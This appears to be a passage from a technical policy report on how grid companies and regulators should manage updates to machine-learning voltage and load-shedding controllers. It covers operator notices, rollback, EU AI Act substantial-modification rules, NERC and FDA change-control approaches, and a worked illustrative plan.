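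Operators need more than a version number to know what to do differently after a controller update. A useful statement describes a situation and an action, such as "After a fault near bus 15 on a hot evening, the controller now disconnects 40 MW instead of 60." Engineers can draw such statements from the replayed cases in which the two versions differ. They should list new errors first, as the research on compatibility suggests, and then changes that affect operators' plans. An operator who isn't told about the change in this example may still expect 60 MW of relief and leave too little reserve.

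The statement should also mention improvements. An operator who sees 40 MW disconnected where she expected 60 may think the controller has failed and disconnect more by hand, even though the voltage is recovering on time.

Operators also need to know how far to trust the current version. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports wide agreement that people need to know an AI system's current and projected performance, its status and what information it has. A confidence percentage beside each recommendation would help only if it matched how often such recommendations were right. If the program gives 200 recommendations a confidence of 90 percent, about 20 should turn out wrong. If 50 do, the figure should have been 75 percent. An update can make these percentages inaccurate even if the program's overall accuracy stays the same, so engineers have to check them again for every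 version. For a new version, it would be more honest to display the test record, such as "no errors in 300 replayed cases", which by the rule of three still allows an error rate of 1 percent.

The valid range is the set of conditions for which engineers have evidence that the program works. It might cover demand between 60 and 110 percent of normal with at most one line out of service. When a second line trips, the screen should show that the program is outside that range, and the program should stop recommending actions or hand over to the fallback controller. Engineers should set the range from their tests and keep it separate from the learning program, because a neural network can give a confident answer in conditions absent from its training.

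Practice helps operators apply a written change under pressure. They could run two or three of the cases where the versions differ, without knowing in advance which ones contain an error. They should also practise with the program switched off, because the laboratory participants did worst at recovering after a failure. A grid company can measure whether this works by comparing how quickly operators spot a bad recommendation before and after the practice, which is stronger evidence than asking whether they feel prepared.

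Finally, operators need to be able to restore an earlier version of the controller. If the controller learns continuously, engineers must regularly save its parameters so that there is an earlier version to restore. The company should keep the previous version ready and agree in advance on what would trigger a return to it, because an operator who has lost track of the situation will be slow to decide. One trigger could be a large gap between predicted and measured voltages in three successive snapshots.

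Returning to an earlier version of the controller can itself disturb the grid. If the new version holds a power station at 1.03 p.u. and the old one would hold it at 1.05, an instant switch raises the set-point by 0.02 p.u., so the change may have to be gradual. The old version may also have been retired because the grid had changed. While it is kept as a fallback, engineers should rerun its tests on recent grid snapshots and stop offering it once it fails them.

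### The extra work for operators

All of this gives operators more to read and practise, although companies are buying these tools partly to reduce operators' workload. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation in 2022. Its report lists data overload and operators' growing cognitive load among the problems AI might help with. OATI, which sells such software, describes a widening gap between the information operators have and the time they have to act on it in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. PNNL also wants to support human oversight without overwhelming operators with information.

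The objection is serious because too many notices would create the same habitual acceptance they were meant to prevent. An agent retrained twice a week would produce 104 notices a year. If only four of them described a change that mattered to operators, operators would learn from the other 100 that they could safely click through.

Engineers can send operators fewer notices by replaying test cases, interrupting them only when an update changes an outcome or an action they plan around, and logging the rest. Suppliers should not set that threshold alone, since they have an interest in making updates look minor. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists a reluctance to oversimplify among the habits of organisations that run dangerous systems safely, along with close attention to how the system is performing now. Because a short notice leaves things out, operators should be able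 to open the full cases behind a one-sentence summary when they have time.

Updates to one controller need not take much of an operator's time. If each of the 104 updates required five minutes of reading and one in ten required half an hour of practice, each operator would spend about 14 hours a year on them. Operators could do most of this away from the control desk and none of it during a disturbance. With 20 such tools, however, each operator would spend 280 hours a year, or about seven working weeks. For updates to thousands of inverters, operators would need to be told only about the combined effect on the parts of the grid they manage.

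The work of training operators for each update is therefore a stronger reason to update less often than to skip the training. A company could combine small updates into one monthly release, unless a fault needs fixing sooner, and weigh the benefit lost by waiting against the training saved.

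## Rules for approving changes to a controller in service

A grid company that combines small updates into a monthly release still has to decide which updates need a new approval. The European Union's 2024 AI Act includes a rule for systems that continue to learn. The rule applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may exclude many grid controllers.

### When a grid controller is high-risk

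The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, lists AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, clarifies that a component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

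The load-shedding agent would probably qualify by its purpose, because it exists to stop a voltage collapse, but a program that only reduces line losses would not. The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

A controller like the Jiangsu agent could be classed as high-risk or not. Its reward combined voltage limits with line losses, so a supplier could describe it as an energy-saving tool. However, if it set the generators' voltages directly, a bad update could damage equipment. A supplier might answer that a shield would block any dangerous set-point, so the agent's failure alone would endanger nobody. The shield would then be the safety component, and the learning program could be exempt from the high-risk duties. That exemption is reasonable only if the shield blocks every dangerous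 action, and the shields tested so far do not.

The Commission's examples support a narrow reading of "safety component". Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property. On that basis, the Commission excludes a program that warns the control room of a possible outage, because operators decide what to do and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which are more dangerous when operators rely too heavily on the program, a tendency called automation bias.

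The Commission's electricity examples don't include a controller that acts on the grid. The closest comparison is from road traffic, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but one that only analyses traffic flow is not. By analogy, inverters and switching agents that act on their own are more likely to be high-risk than a program that advises operators.

The boundary of the high-risk category is still unclear because programs that detect anomalies in grid data appear on both of the Commission's lists. They are high-risk when they support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not when they flag anomalies for an operator to check, and one program could do both. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the Commission's draft guidelines a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

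### Changes planned in advance

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider (normally the company that develops it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a modification as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

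Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For the verification problem, this means the provider has to describe the set T of permitted policies before learning begins.

A controller that learns one sensitivity can meet this condition with a range, such as 0.03 to 0.05 p.u. per megavar. For a neural network retrained twice a week, the provider can describe the training procedure but not the policies it will produce. Schnurr (2026) concludes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the rule can cover online learning if the provider anticipated and assessed the resulting changes in performance and they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. On this reading, the rule does not cover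 a change that falls outside those limits, even if the provider followed the planned procedure.

The distinction between planned and substantial changes matters most for ordinary retraining. If a provider's plan covers weekly retraining on voltage measurements and sets fixed limits on performance, a new version within those limits needs no new assessment. Adding weather forecasts as an input would fall outside the plan and may affect accuracy or robustness, so it may be a substantial change. Using the controller for emergency load shedding would change its purpose and almost certainly be substantial.

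Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr cites, manufacturers do not have to redo tests in a new assessment on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. For example, a provider that changes only the program that schedules a controller's updates could keep the existing proof that every permitted gain is stable.

The weakest part of the arrangement is that the provider judges its own plan. Article 43 prescribes internal control for high-risk systems in electricity supply, so no outside body takes part in the assessment. The same company writes the plan, decides whether it is strict enough and judges whether each update fits it. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. They have a reason to write a broad plan, because it lets them avoid later assessments. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems through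 further legislation.

An update can also stay within its plan and still disrupt other systems. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital program that estimates patients' risk before surgery. A planned update makes it more accurate, but two other programs that use its score now receive values outside the range on which their providers validated them. These programs may perform worse even though they haven't changed.

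The same could happen on a grid. Suppose engineers tested a load-shedding agent on faults that began with voltages between 0.98 and 1.05 p.u. An update to a separate voltage controller then raises the normal voltage to 1.06 p.u. to reduce losses, which the voltage controller's own plan permits. Faults now begin at a voltage outside the range on which the load-shedding agent was tested. A grid company therefore needs to list the equipment that depends on each controller and include that equipment when it tests an update.

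Schnurr's paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, whose work on the subject received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in predictable rules, but the problem in the hospital example could justify stricter ones. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

### Instructions, records and monitoring

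Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to describe the planned changes in the instructions for use, so a grid company knows what kinds of update to expect. The article does not expressly require a notice to operators each time a new version takes control.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A voltage controller could create such a loop by learning only from the conditions it produces. If it always keeps the voltage near 1.05 p.u., its recent data contain few examples of low voltage, and retraining on those data may make it worse at correcting low voltage. Including a fixed set of low-voltage cases in every training run would reduce the risk.

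The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. Article 14 covers automation bias and the ability to override or stop a system. Under the Act, a proof of stability therefore cannot replace this oversight. Inverters act too fast for a stop button to prevent a problem, so their oversight has to include choosing the controller version and its permitted range in advance.

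After a system goes into service, its provider must collect and review experience with it to see whether it needs correcting. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the law firm CMS, the deadline is 15 days in most cases, with a separate deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure. Such disruption counts as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". A power failure like Britain's in 2019, after which supply returned within 45 minutes, might not qualify unless it also caused serious harm to people or property. A bad update that a fallback controller contained would almost certainly not qualify. The provider and the grid company would have to agree to share reports of such near misses, which could reveal a weakness before it causes a blackout.

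If a grid company makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The wind-farm owners in South Australia lacked this kind of information about the limit in their turbines.

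### The delay to December 2027

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for electricity supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the duties on feedback loops, logging, instructions and oversight. The amendment did not postpone Article 43, on conformity assessment, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

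The Act will apply to controllers already in service by then only if their designs change significantly after that date. According to the amendment's explanatory text, a provider can continue to supply new units of the same model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their designs change.

This exemption suits a fixed product better than one that learns. A company could install a neural-network controller in November 2027, retrain it for years and argue that its design never changed, because retraining changed only its parameters, not its layers or inputs. By then, its behaviour could be completely different. Guidelines that defined a design change partly by behaviour would close this gap.

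### Qualified changes in North America

North American grid rules are based on the equipment's effect on the grid, whether or not it uses AI. Under NERC's standard FAC-002, planners must study the reliability impact when the owner of an existing facility, such as a power station, wants to make a "qualified change". The planning coordinator, the organisation responsible for planning in an area, publishes its own definition of the term.

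Whether a learned update requires a new interconnection study depends on where the facility is and how the definition of a change used there treats control software. A definition based on a power station's capacity would miss an update that changes how the controller responds to a fault, as the software fix at Hornsea One did. A definition that included any change in dynamic response could cover almost every update to a learning controller. Interconnection studies are far too slow to repeat twice a week, so under the broader definition the owner would have to stop the controller from learning or find a way to have the whole range of updates studied at once.

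A planner could do this by simulating the facility at the extremes of its permitted settings and treating anything beyond them as a qualified change. This would bring the North American approach close to the European one. The important difference is that the planner, who has a model of the surrounding grid, would examine the range, so the supplier would not be the only judge of its own plan.

### Change control plans for medical devices

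Medicine has the most developed model for approving changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

A plan has three parts. A description of modifications states what may change. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and what results a version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and in combination. An early example is the plan for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, and the manufacturer used the plan to allow for future modifications.

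The authorisation shows that a regulator can approve changes before they exist, but it does not show that the later versions were safe. A bad image from heart-imaging software affects one patient at a time, and a clinician can often repeat the scan, whereas one update on thousands of inverters can affect a whole region in the same second. A grid plan therefore needs to cover combined effects in more detail than a typical medical plan.

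European law is less clear, even for medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the AI Act's rule and the medical-device rules fit together when a device keeps learning. For grid companies, the main advantage of the FDA's approach is that someone outside the manufacturer reviews the plan before the first update.

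### An illustrative plan for a voltage controller

The following plan is invented. It covers one controller that multiplies each voltage deviation by a gain k and changes its reactive power by the result, with the opposite sign. Engineers release at most one new version a month:

| Part of the plan | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Gain between 3 and 6; inactive range between 1 and 3 percent either side of nominal voltage; nothing else |
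| Evidence for the range | Stability calculation for every permitted gain, with sensitivities from 0.08 to 0.12 and a delay of up to one step |
| Replay tests | A year of snapshots, simulated line outages and repeated voltage dips; reject any version that breaks a limit the first approved version kept |
| Shadow operation | Two weeks, extended if no large voltage deviation occurs |
| Notice to operators | At the start of each operator's first shift, with any change to an outcome they plan around |
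| Rollback | Automatic return to a fixed gain of 4 if deviations alternate in sign and grow three times in a row |
| Expiry | New assessment if the measured sensitivity leaves the range 0.08 to 0.12 |

The gain limits ensure that, outside the inactive range, the deviation shrinks by at least 24 percent per step. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − xk, where x is the sensitivity and k is the gain, and this factor lies between 0.28 and 0.76 across the permitted values. With a delay of one step, the controller is stable only if xk is below 1, and the largest permitted value is 0.12 × 6 = 0.72. The plan has to state the delay as well as the gain, because an engineer who later replaced the communication link could otherwise change the delay and invalidate the proof without changing the controller.

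The replay tests compare each version with the first approved one because small increases between versions can accumulate. If the plan instead allowed each version to have average voltage deviations up to 2 percent larger than its predecessor's, the deviations could double after three years of monthly releases even if every release passed (1.02³⁶ ≈ 2.04).

The expiry condition is needed because a new line or a different switching arrangement can make the stability calculation wrong. The plan must also include the return to a gain of 4, because an unforeseen change of controller might itself count as a substantial modification.

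### What shadow operation can miss

Shadow operation is a good way to find missing data, wrong units, slow calculations and unexpected differences between versions. It uses current conditions, which stored snapshots may not include.

But the shadow version's actions are not applied to the grid, so the trial does not show their effects. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.1, the controller in service has a gain of 5, and the candidate has a gain of 25. A deviation of 0.02 p.u. falls to 0.01 and then 0.005 as the existing controller corrects it. The candidate proposes corrections of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 units of reactive power, which look large but shrink steadily. If the candidate were in control, the same deviation would become −0.03 and then 0.045, and the swings would keep growing.

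A range of permitted gains would exclude this candidate. For a neural network without such a range, engineers need a closed-loop simulation, in which each proposed action changes the next voltage. They should run it before shadow operation, because they might skip it after seeing two weeks of reassuring live data.

A staged release, in which a few devices receive the update first, does let the new version experience its own effects. It can still miss problems that depend on how many devices have changed. Take ten inverters at almost the same point, with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a gain of 1 each. Together they multiply the voltage deviation by

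1 − 0.1 × (sum of the gains),

which is zero, so they remove it in one step. An update raises each gain to 2.5. With one inverter updated the factor is −0.15, and with six it is −0.9, so the deviation still shrinks. With seven it is −1.05 and the voltage becomes unstable. A trial on half the inverters would have succeeded. Engineers therefore have to calculate the effect of the full release before the first device receives it, and use the stages to check whether the measurements agree.

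### When to return to an earlier version

Rollback means returning to an earlier version or a fixed controller. A rollback plan needs a trigger that works at the speed of the equipment. If a program changes set-points slowly, the trigger can compare predicted and measured voltages in three successive snapshots taken five minutes apart. An inverter that acts every 100 milliseconds could act 6,000 times between the first and third snapshots, so it needs an automatic trigger on the device.

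If the learning controller takes over again as soon as the voltage recovers, an automatic trigger might cause the two controllers to alternate, and Branicky's example showed that switching between two stable systems can produce instability. After a rollback, the fixed controller should stay in charge until an engineer has found the cause and released the learning one. This sacrifices some performance after a false alarm, but on a grid that is usually less harmful than returning control to a faulty controller.

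Other warning signs need investigation more than immediate rollback. If the gain reaches 6 and stays there for several releases, learning may be adjusting it to compensate for a grid change not anticipated in the plan. The controller is still within its proven range, so this is not an emergency, but widening the range without finding out why the gain stays at 6 would defeat the purpose of having a range.

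### How strict a plan should be

The illustrative plan excludes continuous learning, because replay and shadow operation both need a finished version. The AI Act would still allow it, since a provider could describe a permitted range and let the parameters move within it at any time. The provider's plan would then have to rely on a proof for the whole range, continuous monitoring and automatic rollback. This is feasible for a controller with one gain or a monotone curve. For a neural network with 34,000 freely changing parameters, the practical choices are periodic releases or a shield that works regardless of the policy.

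A more serious objection is that plans may be too loose. A provider could write that a controller will "adapt to changing grid conditions" and then claim that the plan covers almost any change. Reviewers can test for this by asking for the worst version of the controller that the plan allows, and assessing that version instead of the first one. For the illustrative controller, they would check the highest and lowest gains against the highest and lowest sensitivities, with and without the delay. If the provider can neither identify a worst case nor bound it, the plan does not usefully limit the controller's behaviour.

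This test also gives the grid company or an outside body a reason to review the plan. A provider may believe it has found the worst case even though it lacks a model of the surrounding network, which the grid company has. European law does not require such a review for electricity systems, but a grid company can make it a condition of buying the controller.

Plans can also delay useful corrections. If a known fault has a 0.5 percent chance each day of disconnecting a power station, there is a 14 percent chance that it will do so during a 30-day wait for the next release. Hornsea One failed four days before its scheduled software fix. But an untested correction can introduce a worse fault, and engineers are most likely to hurry in the hours after they discover a problem.

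A plan can reduce this conflict by treating restrictions and corrections separately. Operators could immediately limit a power station's output or switch to the fallback controller, since neither requires new software. The correction could then go through the replay tests and a closed-loop simulation within a day or two, with a shorter period of shadow operation. The plan should list in advance which tests engineers may shorten and who can authorise it, and the restriction should stay in place until the full tests are complete.
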